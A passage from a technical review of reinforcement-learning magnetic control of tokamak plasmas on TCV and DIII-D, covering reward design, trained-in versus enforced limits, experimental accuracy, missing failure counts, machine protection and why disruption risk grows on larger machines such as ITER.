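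The same technique dealt with a fault in TCV's power supplies. A coil's current passes through zero when it changes direction, and if the controller requests too little voltage at that moment, the supply can get stuck and deliver no current for some time. This may make control less accurate or even destabilize the plasma. The engineers found the fault hard to simulate, so they added a reward for keeping coil currents away from zero. The policy learned to request a high voltage whenever a current had to change direction, so that the current moved quickly through the range where the supply can get stuck.

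This is a neat way to use engineers' knowledge of a machine without modelling the fault. However, it trains the policy to avoid stuck coils but not to recover from one. If a coil sticks anyway, the policy will receive a pattern of readings that did not occur in its training.

The team discovered other problems only after a policy had found an unexpected way to earn its reward. In early versions, the policy tended to use a different set of coils to reproduce the effect of one of the two transformer circuits. This worked for the plasma, but the imbalance put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so the team added a reward for keeping the currents in the two circuits close together. The policy's freedom to choose its method could also help. When the goals covered only the plasma's position and current, the policy made the plasma round, which eliminated the vertical instability.

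The unwanted use of the coils matters more for safety. The first reward didn't account for the forces on the structure, so training didn't discourage the policy from producing large ones. Conventional controllers usually assign separate jobs to the two groups of coils, which would have avoided the problem even if no one had written down the reason for the separation.

### Why a trained-in limit can fail

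The termination conditions exist only in the simulator, and Tracey and colleagues point out that nothing computes the reward during a real experiment either. On TCV, the network computes voltages by multiplying and adding its inputs, and no step compares a coil current with its maximum. The network only tends to choose voltages that kept the current below that limit during training.

Enforcing a limit would require a safety layer outside the network. For example, whenever a coil reached a set current, software could replace any voltage that would increase the current further. This would work as long as the current reading was correct and the power supply responded in time. Loon's onboard computers enforced the minimum battery charge with this kind of layer. A trained-in limit, by contrast, depends on the policy, the simulator and the range of training conditions all being good enough.

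Ending simulated runs at the limit also means the policy cannot learn how to recover after crossing it, such as by bringing a coil current back below the maximum or moving a plasma back when it has strayed too far. If a disturbance on TCV pushes the machine past a limit, the policy continues to issue voltages in a situation it was not trained for. Letting some runs continue past a limit, where the simulator is still reliable, would provide that training.

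The network is also hard to inspect. Felici calls the learned policy a black box, unlike conventional controllers, whose settings usually have a clear relation to their behaviour. An engineer who wants a wider safety margin for one coil cannot find the relevant number in the network and change it, but has to change the reward or the termination condition, retrain the policy and test whether the margin has grown. The new policy may also differ in other ways.

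Trained-in limits are still useful, as long as nobody treats them as the last line of defence. A controller that rarely approaches a limit seldom triggers the machine's protection, which saves experiments and spares the equipment. Training can also cover limits that are harder to enforce directly than a cap on voltage. The edge safety factor, for example, depends on the plasma's shape and current together, and a simple rule that adjusted one coil could upset both.

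### The 2023 follow-up

Tracey and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the original controllers, tried to make them more accurate and quicker to train. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from a stricter reward. The original reward gave full marks for a shape error of 0.5 centimetres, so the policy gained nothing by reducing the error further. The new one gave full marks only for zero error, 0.71 for an error of 0.5 centimetres and 0.1 for an error of 2.5 centimetres. In simulations of a simple, steady plasma, the average error fell from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres.

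A harder task was to produce a "snowflake" plasma, which has two X-points close together. An X-point is where the plasma's edge crosses itself, and researchers often shape the magnetic field to create one so that escaping particles flow from it to a chosen part of the wall. Most training runs that used the stricter reward for the X-points' positions from the start didn't establish the snowflake shape. A policy far from the goal scores almost nothing whatever it does, so it gets little information about how to improve. Training with the looser reward first and the stricter one afterwards cut the error in those positions by 57% in simulation.

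The original policies also tended to settle at slightly the wrong plasma current. Conventional controllers correct such errors by adding them up over time, but a network without memory cannot do this. Tracey and colleagues therefore gave the policy the average current error since the start of the run as an extra input. In simulation this removed much of the bias, though shape errors rose slightly. They preferred this to a recurrent policy, which has memory but is more likely to learn the simulator's peculiarities.

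The researchers divided a long experiment into shorter pieces to speed up training. Some simulators ran the whole experiment while others started partway through, so the policy could practise a difficult later step without first completing the earlier ones. With three pieces, the policy reached a reward of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40. The researchers also used 1,000 simulators instead of 5,000 and accepted less precise solutions from FGE, which made training two to three times faster with little effect on the simulated result.

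Splitting the experiment into pieces for training could have weakened a limit that the policy learned in training. Coil currents reset at the start of each piece, so a policy might learn to raise them aggressively without ever reaching the maximum it would reach in a full experiment. Tracey and colleagues considered this risk and kept some simulators running the full experiment. They saw no sign of the problem in simulation or in the one TCV experiment they ran to check.

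The researchers also tested a trained policy on targets it had not practised. Moving the target shape down by 2 centimetres reduced the reward only slightly, from 98.5 to 97.3. A shift of 10 centimetres reduced it to 84.7, and one of 20 centimetres to 33.5, because the policy no longer formed the X-point. Each policy therefore works well only near its training targets, and a new target needs at least a test in simulation before anyone tries it on the machine.

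A better score in simulation did not guarantee a better result on TCV. For the steady plasma, the stricter reward cut the simulated shape error from 0.35 to 0.18 centimetres, compared with a policy from the same updated training system, but the error on the machine was larger, at 0.86 centimetres against 0.70. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the stricter policy may have performed worse there. The error was small at first and grew during the experiment, which fits this explanation, because a mismatch in resistance gradually moves the coil currents away from those the policy was trained on. However, each policy was tested in only one experiment, so ordinary variation between experiments could also account for the difference.

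In the snowflake experiment, the policy brought the plasma's two X-points close to their intended separation. While it was in control, its average error in their positions was 1.7 centimetres, compared with 3.7 in an earlier experiment. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically, its edge switched back and forth between the two X-points, and 0.58 seconds after handover the plasma disrupted. This happened even though the reward during training had discouraged undesirable plasma states and the policy had performed well in simulation.

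Tracey and colleagues conclude that the gap between simulator and machine now limits accuracy more than the training does. They propose varying the plasma's properties more realistically and using experimental data to improve either the simulator or the policy. But TCV data are scarce, and a policy trained on a few experiments might fit their peculiarities instead of the machine's general behaviour.

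### Learning a plan instead of a controller

Later projects applied the approach to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy for the American tokamak DIII-D. This policy also uses raw magnetic signals, but it was trained in a different simulator, NSFsim. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites further work on magnetic control for the Chinese machines EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U.

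At TCV, another group used reinforcement learning to plan the end of an experiment, when operators have to reduce the plasma's current and energy without causing a disruption. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025) describes a simulator partly learned from 311 past experiments, only five of which involved the high-performance plasmas of most interest. The algorithm ran many copies of the simulator, each with different values for the uncertain quantities, and searched for a plan that stayed clear of instability limits in all of them.

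Engineers can check every value in the resulting timetable against the machine's limits before the experiment begins, which they cannot do for a policy that sets each voltage in response to live sensor readings. The journal version, *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, presents such offline planning as easier to apply to future tokamaks, where safety is critical, than real-time control by reinforcement learning. After a few trial experiments, five high-performance plasmas in a row ended at low current and low energy, though the article advises caution because the sample is so small. The group then planned the end of an experiment with about 20% more current, for which TCV had no earlier examples, and both attempts succeeded.

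A checked timetable doesn't guarantee a safe ending, because the real plasma may depart from it. The controllers that follow the timetable have to correct the difference, and they can reach a limit that the timetable avoids.

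## The plasma experiments on TCV

Degrave and colleagues first had one policy carry out the basic maneuvers of a tokamak experiment in about a second. They then trained policies to produce harder plasma shapes and to control two plasmas at once. In every experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held it until a preset handover time, when the policy took over the coils.

### The basic demonstration

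The policy took over control 0.0872 seconds into the experiment. It first steadied the plasma current at 110 kiloamperes, then raised it to 150. Next it stretched the plasma, increasing its elongation (height divided by width) from 1.24 to 1.44. This raised the growth rate of the vertical instability to 150 per second. At that rate, a small uncorrected vertical displacement grows 2.7-fold in about 7 milliseconds, or 67 control steps.

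The policy then shifted the plasma vertically by 10 centimetres. Until then, contact with protective tiles on the wall had defined the plasma's edge. The policy changed this by creating an X-point, where the edge crosses itself. Finally, it returned the plasma to its condition at handover and lowered the current to 70 kiloamperes for a safe shutdown.

Degrave and colleagues considered it reasonable to aim for a current within 5 kiloamperes of the target and a plasma edge within 2 centimetres. From 0.1 to 1.0 seconds, the errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. They were smallest while the plasma had its X-point, at 0.28 kiloamperes and 0.53 centimetres.

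These are root-mean-square errors, meaning the square root of the average squared error. Large errors count heavily, but a brief one can still be impossible to detect from the result. If the current had been 5 kiloamperes off for 14 milliseconds and on target the rest of the time, the error would also have been 0.62 kiloamperes. The team therefore also plotted the measured values and their targets over time.

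### Four harder shapes

Each of the harder shapes had its own policy, which started from a low-elongation plasma. The table gives the root-mean-square errors that Degrave and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Plasma current (kA) | Plasma edge (cm) | Other quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic demonstration | 0.62 | 0.75 | |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Elongation: 0.018 |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
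| Negative triangularity | 3.5 | 1.3 | Triangularity: 0.070 |
| Snowflake | 0.50 | 0.65 | X-point positions: 3.7 cm |

The elongated plasma was almost twice as tall as it was wide. Its instability grew at a rate above 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected displacement would have grown by about 15% between voltage commands. The team calculated this rate from the simulator's equations, using the plasma shape reconstructed after the experiment. The shape was a severe test of the policy but within TCV's existing capabilities. TCV had held highly elongated plasmas before, and Cruz and colleagues had tested an improved conventional controller for them in 2013.

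The team based the ITER-like shape on the plasma proposed for ITER. Beams of neutral particles heated the TCV plasma into H-mode, in which a plasma keeps its energy longer. The policy withstood a rise in normalised pressure to 1.12, although it had no direct measurement of pressure and had trained only on runs in which pressure stayed constant. It also withstood edge-localised modes, the repeated bursts at the edge of an H-mode plasma. The experiment shows that a policy trained without such changes can cope with them, but a single heated experiment can't establish how often it would.

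A plasma with negative triangularity has a cross-section shaped like a reversed D, with the flat side facing outward. Physicists study it because it holds energy well without the steep edge pressure gradient typical of H-mode. Degrave and colleagues aimed for a triangularity of −0.8, with an X-point at each corner.

The snowflake's two X-points spread the escaping particles over several places on the wall. The policy formed the X-points 34 centimetres apart and then brought them to within 6.6 centimetres of each other. The error in their positions was 3.7 centimetres, more than half the final separation, though it was measured over the whole movement. Tracey and colleagues report an error of 3.5 centimetres for the earlier policy in simulation, almost as large as on TCV. Most of the inaccuracy therefore probably came from training, and a more faithful simulator alone would not have removed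 it.

All the errors in current and edge position were within the targets for the basic demonstration, but Degrave and colleagues note that the accuracy needed depends on the experiment. A physicist studying how heat reaches the wall might need accurate X-point positions in a snowflake more than an accurate outline of the main plasma.

### Two plasmas at once

In the last demonstration, the policy controlled "droplets", two separate plasmas one above the other in the same vessel. It held both for the full 200 milliseconds of the test while raising their currents to the same target. The team had disconnected the coil inside the vessel that makes fast vertical corrections, considering it unnecessary for these plasmas, leaving 18 of the usual 19 coils. The simulated training runs also lasted 200 milliseconds, so the experiment did not test whether the policy could control the droplets for longer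 than it had in training.

DeepMind (2022) said that no one had stabilised droplets on TCV before. Live Science's *Nuclear fusion is one step closer with new AI breakthrough* wrongly reports that no one had even attempted the shape. *Plasma breakdown and current formation in single core and doublet configurations* (Sinha, 2017) describes a highly reproducible way to form two-lobed plasmas, or doublets, on TCV. The doublets lasted 30 milliseconds with microwave heating.

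Keeping such plasmas in place was harder. In *Doublet Configuration Plasmas on the TCV Tokamak*, Duval, Reimerdes and colleagues report one experiment in which the upper plasma drifted towards the lower after 20 milliseconds. In another, with separate heating for each lobe, the lobes stayed in position but the plasma disrupted after 20 milliseconds. Researchers at TCV already knew how to create two plasmas, so the new achievement in 2022 was keeping them under control for several times longer.

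### Repeatability and measurement

Degrave and colleagues tested repeatability by running one policy twice with the same targets. The first run had no external heating. In the second, heating began about 0.65 seconds after the plasma formed, so the two runs are comparable for roughly 0.56 seconds after handover. The controller performed similarly in both.

The trained policy involves no randomness, so any difference between the runs had to come from the plasma, the sensors or the rest of the machine. The runs were consecutive shots (single experiments on a tokamak), numbered 70599 and 70600, and probably took place on the same day. TCV's condition changes from day to day, so a repeat a week later would have been a harder test. No such repeat is known for any of the policies in the trial.

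Some quantities also settled slightly off target. Plasma current was one, and Tracey and colleagues later tried to correct the error. Degrave and colleagues give elongation as another example. A repeatability test can miss this kind of error because two runs may agree closely while both are off target.

After each experiment, the team used a program called LIUQE to reconstruct the plasma's edge from the magnetic readings. They measured the distance from each of 32 target points to this edge, and took the root mean square of the distances over all points and times as the shape error. If the edge were 4 centimetres off at one point and perfect at the other 31, the error would be only 0.7 centimetres.

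Researchers usually assess a shape controller by reconstructing the plasma's shape after the shot. The reconstructed edge typically agrees to within about 1 centimetre with the edge derived from camera images. If the tracking and reconstruction errors were in the same direction, the total error in the basic demonstration could have been about 1.75 centimetres, still within the 2-centimetre aim. For the elongated plasma, the same worst case gives 2.6 centimetres. The reconstruction also relies on many of the same magnetic sensors as the policy, so a badly calibrated sensor could cause errors in both the control and the reconstruction used to check it.

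### How many shots failed?

Felici told Live Science that learned controllers ran about 100 shots over several days. TCV usually completes 30 to 35 shots a day, so this is about three full days of operation. The 2022 article presents six main demonstrations and a few further observations. Neither account gives the number of failures or how many attempts each shape took.

The team's later talks, including Felici's, also give no count of failed shots. In slides from 2023, Degrave and colleagues show two early shots beside the goal of keeping the plasma alive: number 66308, labelled 0.024 seconds, and number 66725, labelled 0.55 seconds. The slides do not explain these times, but if they are how long the plasma survived, the first attempt failed almost at once.

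The published errors therefore measure how accurately the policies controlled the plasmas in the experiments the team chose to present, but they are little help in estimating how often a policy lost control. Even if no disruption had occurred in any of the 100 shots, the upper bound on the disruption rate would be about 3% per shot, close to the rate recorded in routine experiments at JET. That calculation also treats the shots as tests of one controller, although they involved several policies and plasma shapes.

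The missing count matters more because the team wanted to use the method for riskier experiments. Ambrogio Fasoli of the Swiss Plasma Center told Fortune (2022) that the method let researchers take risks they would not otherwise dare take. He said some of the shapes came very close to the limits of the system, where the plasma might collapse and cause damage. A record of failures for each shape would have shown whether the policies were reliable enough to justify those risks.

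Other physicists pointed to gaps in the trial. In Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, Ghim Young-chul of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology notes that tokamaks have other important instabilities to control. Karel van de Plassche, of the Dutch Institute for Fundamental Energy Research, wanted training simulators to include detailed physics of turbulence and of the plasma's interaction with magnetic fields. The policies had learned to control the plasma's position, shape and total current, which is weak evidence that they could also control instabilities their simulator left out.

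### The missing comparison with conventional control

No published experiment from the 2022 trial compares a learned policy with TCV's conventional controller on the same target. Felici's slides and those from 2023 both contain tables comparing the two methods, but the tables list features instead of measured results. According to the 2023 table, conventional controllers can in principle remove steady errors, but learned policies are not guaranteed to do so when something disturbs the plasma.

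Tracey and colleagues also describe an "accuracy gap" between conventional and learned controllers, which they were trying to reduce. They don't quantify it, but several of them had helped build the original policies, so their acknowledgement of the gap is good evidence that the learned controllers weren't yet the more accurate choice. The small errors in the 2022 demonstrations are consistent with this, because a conventional controller might have achieved smaller ones.

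A fair comparison would give both controllers the same sequence of targets, alternate them on the same day, and repeat the test on other days. It would count disruptions as well as errors. To test the claim that learning saves work, it would also have to record how many hours engineers spent on each controller before its first successful shot.

### Did the method save design effort?

Degrave and colleagues claim a "notable reduction in design effort" for new plasma shapes. Engineers change the targets, adjust the reward if necessary and train again, instead of redesigning several feedback loops. Felici adds that, after some trial and error, the team found one reward function that worked for most cases.

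The claim is plausible, but the team published no measurement of the hours saved. In a later conference abstract, Ian Davies of DeepMind claimed only that the method has "the potential to reduce the effort". Engineers also did much of the work before turning to any particular shape, when they built the simulator and modelled the sensors and power supplies. They can reuse this work for each new shape, so the method should save more on a machine like TCV, which produces many shapes, than on one that repeats the same plasma.

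Training each new policy also takes days of computer time, and Tracey and colleagues report that complicated tasks could take weeks. Engineers can do other work while a policy trains, but the wait makes it harder to change an experiment in response to the morning's results.

Reusing a policy can shorten training. Tracey and colleagues took a policy trained for a plasma current of 150 kiloamperes and tested it on other targets in simulation. Its reward fell only from 98.5 to 94.7 at 160 kiloamperes, but it fell to 76.7 at 100. With further training on the new target, the policy recovered faster than a new one could learn from scratch. But when they moved the target shape down by 20 centimetres, starting from the old policy was worse than starting from scratch.

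Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably have stabilised the droplets, though with a lot of work on coil timetables, real-time estimates of the plasma and controller tuning. They write that their approach needed only a new starting state and a new reward. This understates the work somewhat, because the droplet simulations also used a different model of the plasma current, assumed a plasma without pressure and varied the parameters differently. Making these changes was probably still much less work than designing a conventional controller for two plasmas.

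Later work at TCV supports the concession. In *First Achievement of Stationary Doublet Plasmas in the TCV Tokamak*, Heiss, Felici and colleagues report doublets lasting up to 2 seconds, ten times as long as the droplets of 2022. Their controller, which appears to be a conventional design, sets the coil voltages from estimated errors in the position of the plasma's edge. Unlike the droplets, the doublets had a shared outer layer of plasma surrounding both lobes. *Stable doublet plasmas in the TCV tokamak*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes them as the first long-lived, stationary doublets.

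The work took considerable effort, as Degrave and colleagues had expected. The doublet team first had to extend the simulator to plasmas with more than one centre and model how current spreads through them. Heiss, Felici and colleagues explain in *Simulation and Control of Doublet Plasmas in TCV* that they used FGE, the simulator used to train the learned policies, to test controllers and to derive a simpler model for tuning them. A good simulator evidently helps conventional designers too, so the simulator, rather than reinforcement learning, may account for some of the effort saved in 2022.

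Conventional control has also become easier to apply to new shapes. *High-power X-Point Target divertor experiments on the TCV tokamak* (2026) describes a plasma with a second X-point along the path of its exhaust. Most earlier attempts at TCV used precomputed coil currents, which researchers had to adjust from shot to shot until the distance between the X-points was right. A new feedback controller reaches the right distance about 200 milliseconds after it starts, without those repeated attempts. Measuring how much effort learning saves would now require a comparison with a controller like this.

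## Machine protection on TCV and on tokamaks that tolerate fewer disruptions

Training penalised the TCV policies for entering conditions that lead to disruptions, but Degrave and colleagues warn that the policies "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". They advise having a fallback controller or an interlock on less tolerant tokamaks. They give this advice when discussing the method's use on other machines, which suggests that they considered TCV robust enough to risk disruptions.

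Neither their article nor Felici's talk mentions a fallback controller ready to take over from a running policy. Felici lists a traditional controller as part of the code in TCV's control system, but the experiments needed one anyway to form the plasma before handover. The case for running the policies on TCV must therefore rest on other features of the experiments.

### What limited the risk on TCV

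A conventional controller formed each plasma, so the policy did not have to handle the start of the experiment, when gas turns into plasma and the current first rises. This also meant that the policy started from conditions similar to those at the start of its training runs. However, the handover came at a preset time, and Degrave and colleagues do not describe any check that the plasma was in a suitable state.

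The experiments were also short. A TCV shot lasts one to two seconds, or 10,000 to 20,000 control steps, according to Tracey and colleagues. Short shots limit problems that build up slowly, such as overheating in a coil, and the pause between shots lets engineers look at the data before they try again. The short duration offers little protection against a disruption, which can develop within milliseconds.

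The policy stopped learning when training ended, so engineers could test in simulation the same network that would control the machine. A controller that kept learning during experiments could drift from the tested version. The team also compiled the table of targets into the same program as the network, so operators could not give the policy an untested target during a shot.

Every policy went through automated timing tests before deployment. These tests mattered because an unstable plasma keeps moving when a command is late. The most elongated plasma had a growth rate of 1,400 per second, so a displacement would grow about fourfold in one millisecond. The policy should send ten sets of voltages in that time.

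The network's parameters occupy about one megabyte at four bytes each, and the calculation fits in the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory. With a larger network, the processor would have had to fetch data from main memory, which takes longer and makes the timing less predictable. The network was also trained on a different type of hardware, so the team had to make sure that its results were accurate enough on TCV's processor.

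These checks dealt with software failures. A policy could pass all of them and still send voltages that lost the plasma, as happened in the 2023 snowflake experiment.

### Supervision, fallback and coil protection

TCV also has software that supervises the experiment as a whole. Vu, Felici and colleagues describe one version in *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (2020). This version watches for events such as a growing instability or a heating system close to its energy limit. It gives each event one of five danger levels, from none to extreme, and works out how strongly to react. It then chooses one of five kinds of plan: continue as normal, try to recover, switch to a backup plan, shut down gently, or reduce the damage from a disruption. Once the required reaction reaches shutdown or damage reduction, the software does not lower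 it.

The software's reaction to an event depends on what the event can lead to. Vu and colleagues use two tearing modes as an example. In a tearing mode, magnetic field lines break and reconnect into separate loops, or islands, which worsen the plasma's confinement. One mode mainly reduces the plasma's performance, so the software only tries to recover. The other can trigger a disruption, so the possible reactions extend to damage reduction.

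Researchers tested the supervisor in an experiment that pushed a plasma towards its density limit, beyond which it is likely to disrupt. As they increased the gas flow, the software estimated the plasma's distance from the limit. At the first threshold, it slowed the increase in gas and began to raise the heating power from 0.65 megawatts. At the second, it held the gas flow constant and requested the full 1.3 megawatts. A third threshold would have started a gentle shutdown, but the plasma disrupted before reaching it.

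The disruption shows the weakness of a threshold based on past disruptions, because the next plasma may disrupt sooner. It does not mean that the supervisor was useless, since the team wanted to approach the limit slowly in order to study it. Degrave and colleagues do not say whether this supervisor ran during the learned shots. In the density experiment, the supervisor acted on heating and gas, which would not have stopped a vertical displacement that grew within milliseconds.

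A fallback controller for the coils would have very little time to take over. Suppose monitoring software detects a problem when the plasma is 1 centimetre from its target height, and the fallback can recover it from as far as 3 centimetres away. The time available is $\ln(3)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the growth rate of the displacement. This is about 7 milliseconds for the basic demonstration, which had a growth rate of 150 per second, and 0.8 milliseconds, or eight control steps, for the most elongated plasma.

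The fallback would also start with the coil currents set by the policy. Because the learned policies used coils together that conventional controllers keep separate, the fallback might start far from the conditions in which it works well. Engineers would have to test the fallback from many points along the policy's path, including points where the policy had already begun to fail.

Protecting the coils is simpler because software can compare a current directly with its limit. The published accounts of the learned shots do not describe TCV's coil protection, but *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026) shows how such a layer can work. In this program for simulating tokamak experiments, a controller requests a rate of change for each coil current, and a protection layer first limits that rate:

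$$\dot I_{\text{ok}} = \min\big(\dot I_{\max},\ \max(-\dot I_{\max},\ \dot I_{\text{req}})\big)$$

Here $\dot I_{\text{req}}$ is the requested rate and $\dot I_{\max}$ the highest permitted one. The layer uses the approved rate to calculate the next current, then limits that current to the coil's range. For example, a coil carrying 4.95 kiloamperes might have limits of 5 kiloamperes and 50 kiloamperes per second. If the controller requests 80 kiloamperes per second, the layer reduces the rate to 50. After two milliseconds the current would be 5.05 kiloamperes, so the layer reduces it to 5.

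The same rule would have to be adapted somewhat for the TCV policies, which commanded voltages. A coil's current keeps changing while its power supply responds to a new command. If the full voltage adds 10 amperes per control step and the supply takes five steps to respond, the layer has to intervene while the current is still at least 50 amperes below the limit.

A software layer can fail along with the computer that runs it. On NSTX, an American tokamak, engineers usually relied on older technology, such as relays and hardwired analogue circuits, to protect people and equipment. *Overview of the NSTX Control System* contrasts these with the plasma control system, a fast digital computer that reads more than 200 signals and sends new commands every millisecond. A relay that trips when a current is too high does not depend on that computer, so it would work the same way whether the computer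 ran a conventional controller or a neural network.

### How TCV tolerates disruptions

Shot records show that TCV can continue operating after a disruption. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, which studies how to end experiments safely, reports disruptions in shots 81101 and 81102, so the first disruption did not prevent the next shot. The learned snowflake policy lost its plasma in shot 77505, and the team tested other learned policies in shots 77620 and 77621. The density experiment is further evidence, since researchers would be unlikely to steer towards a disruption on a machine that could not survive one.

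None of this shows how many disruptions TCV can take, or how severe they can be. Ambrogio Fasoli warned that some of the learned shapes came close to conditions that could cause damage, which suggests that TCV's tolerance has limits.

TCV tolerates disruptions in large part because its plasmas hold little energy. At the start of the ramp-down, the high-performance plasmas in that work held roughly 10 to 16 kilojoules of heat. Ten kilojoules would heat about 30 grams of water from room temperature to boiling. A disruption can still concentrate this energy on a small area of the wall.

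As far as it can be reconstructed, the safety argument for shots run by learned policies depended less on preventing disruptions than on TCV's ability to tolerate them. The team could use policies with an unknown failure rate because losing the plasma normally ended only one short experiment.

### Why larger tokamaks need a different argument

The heat stored in a plasma rises steeply with its current. The ramp-down work uses a relation between stored heat $W$ and normalised pressure $\beta_p$ that gives

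$$W = \tfrac{3}{8}\,\mu_0 R_0\,\beta_p I_p^2$$

where $R_0$ is the distance from the machine's axis to the centre of the plasma, $I_p$ the plasma current and $\mu_0$ a physical constant. ITER's planned current is 15 megaamperes, compared with 140 kiloamperes in TCV's main ramp-down experiments. The current is 107 times higher, so its square is about 11,500 times higher.

At the same normalised pressure, 10 kilojoules would become 115 megajoules even if ITER were no wider than TCV. ITER's much larger radius raises this rough scaling estimate further, while a lower normalised pressure would reduce it. If the plasma lost 115 megajoules in one millisecond, the average power would be 115 gigawatts. ITER has a larger wall to absorb the heat, but its area grows by a much smaller factor than the energy.

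The current's magnetic field also stores an energy of $\tfrac{1}{2} L I_p^2$, where $L$ is the plasma's inductance. This energy too rises with the square of the current.

The forces on the machine come from currents in its metal structure. A rapid fall in the plasma current induces currents in the vessel, and a plasma that touches the wall can drive current directly through it. When these currents cross the magnetic field, they push on the metal with a force $BI\ell$, where $B$ is the field, $I$ the current and $\ell$ the length of its path. Suppose a tenth of the plasma current flows through one metre of wall, at right angles to a field of 2 tesla. At TCV's 140 kiloamperes, the force is 28 kilonewtons, about the weight of three tonnes. At ITER's 15 megaamperes, it is 3 meganewtons, or about 300 tonnes.

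A disruption can also produce runaway electrons. As the plasma current collapses, it induces a strong electric field. Fast electrons collide less often than slow ones, so some gain more energy from the field than they lose in collisions and accelerate to nearly the speed of light. They can knock other electrons to high speed, which starts an avalanche. The resulting beam can carry a large current and damage the small area of wall it hits.

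The avalanche of runaway electrons grows exponentially with the plasma current. If their number doubled twice for every megaampere, for example, it would grow by only about 20% at 140 kiloamperes. At 15 megaamperes, it would double 30 times, growing about a billionfold. The actual growth depends on the plasma's density and on measures to stop the avalanche, but even a few initial runaway electrons matter much more at high current.

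Even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma, according to *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024). A disruption can do much less harm if the controller has time to lower the plasma's current first. The ramp-down work cites 3 megaamperes, a fifth of full current, as the level for a benign ending in ITER. For the same inductance, the magnetic energy at that current is only 4% of its full value.

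Larger machines do not necessarily disrupt less often. During a high-performance campaign at JET, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 megaamperes increased the disruption rate in one type of experiment from about 20% to about 50%. At those rates, the chance of completing ten experiments in a row without a disruption falls from about one in nine to about one in a thousand. Most of the campaign's disruptions came at the end of an experiment.

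Shots without disruptions on TCV could not easily show that a controller is safe for a larger machine. Suppose a future tokamak could tolerate one disruption in 1,000 shots. By the same calculation as for Loon's flight hours, showing that a controller met this standard would take about 3,000 shots without a disruption, or 100 full days of operation on TCV at 30 shots a day. Even then, the result would apply to TCV's plasmas and not to larger ones with different instabilities. Justifying a controller's use on ITER would require independent protection and evidence that the controller rarely triggers it.

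### Avoiding tearing modes on DIII-D

DIII-D has almost twice TCV's major radius and can carry a plasma current of up to 2 megaamperes. Seo and colleagues trained a network for it to prevent tearing modes, which they describe as the leading cause of disruptions. The network had a narrower task than the controller on TCV, setting only the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the top of the plasma. The existing control system converted these two settings into coil currents and powers for eight beams. It also kept the edge safety factor close to 3 and limited the twisting force from the beams, to imitate conditions planned for ITER.

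No available physics simulation of tearing was fast enough for this task, so the researchers trained a second neural network on records of past DIII-D experiments. Given the plasma's condition and a proposed control action, it predicted the pressure 25 milliseconds later and the likelihood of a tearing mode, on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller learned by trying actions on this model. Its inputs were the density, temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure, each at 33 points between the centre and the edge of the plasma.

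The reward favours high pressure until the predicted likelihood $T$ reaches a threshold $k$:

$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$\beta_N$ is another measure of normalised pressure. With a threshold of 0.5, the controller earns 2 points for a plasma with $\beta_N = 2$ when the predicted likelihood is 0.49, but loses 0.01 points when it is 0.51. This drop makes staying below the threshold more important than a small gain in pressure. Engineers can make the controller more or less cautious by changing the threshold, but they must then retrain it.

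In one comparison shot, conventional control held $\beta_N$ at 2.3. A large tearing mode appeared at 2.6 seconds, and the plasma disrupted half a second later. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the learned controller kept the plasma going until the planned end of the experiment's main phase. Another conventional shot also avoided disruption, but at a lower $\beta_N$ of 1.7. The learned controller with the middle threshold achieved more pressure over time than that shot.

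The most cautious version, with a threshold of 0.2, kept the likelihood very low until 5 seconds into the experiment, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds and the plasma disrupted. In an analysis after the experiment, the model forecast this instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption. The controller had tried to reduce the beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that the researchers had set to keep the plasma in H-mode. They had not included this minimum in the training.

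A rule meant to keep the plasma in a good state had blocked the action that the policy needed. If the training model had included the minimum, the policy might have learned to act earlier or make more use of the plasma's shape. A safety layer on any machine could also block an action that the policy needs. Engineers need to test the policy with the layer switched on and check what the policy does when the layer repeatedly blocks its commands.

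Another shot that used the learned controller disrupted after control of the plasma current failed, a failure that Seo and colleagues report was unrelated to the network. The tearing likelihood briefly exceeded its threshold and the network brought it back down, but the plasma eventually disrupted because its current was too low. Restricting what a network controls limits the damage it can do, but also leaves it dependent on other controllers whose failures it cannot correct.

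Before the researchers switched on learned control that day, all but one of their shots had disrupted. Afterwards, only two did. The change is encouraging, but there were few shots, and the learned controller ran only in the later ones, so other conditions may also have changed. The researchers also report that the controller reduced the tearing likelihood in 98.6% of the unstable cases in a sample of past data. They calculated this with the same model they used to train the controller, so it shows that the controller had learned its task, but not that real plasmas would respond the same way. The disruption counts are better evidence because they come from real plasmas.

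### Planning a safe ramp-down

A controller can reduce the harm from a possible disruption by lowering the plasma's current and heat before it happens. Doing this too quickly can itself cause a disruption. One danger comes from the Greenwald fraction, which compares the plasma's density with an approximate upper limit:

$$f_{GW} = \frac{\bar n\,\pi a^2}{I_p}$$

The average density $\bar n$ is in units of $10^{20}$ particles per cubic metre, the plasma's half-width $a$ is in metres and its current is in megaamperes. For a plasma with a density of 0.7 and a half-width of 21 centimetres, the fraction is 0.69 at 140 kiloamperes. If the current falls to 100 kiloamperes before the density can drop, the fraction rises to 0.97, close to the limit of 1.

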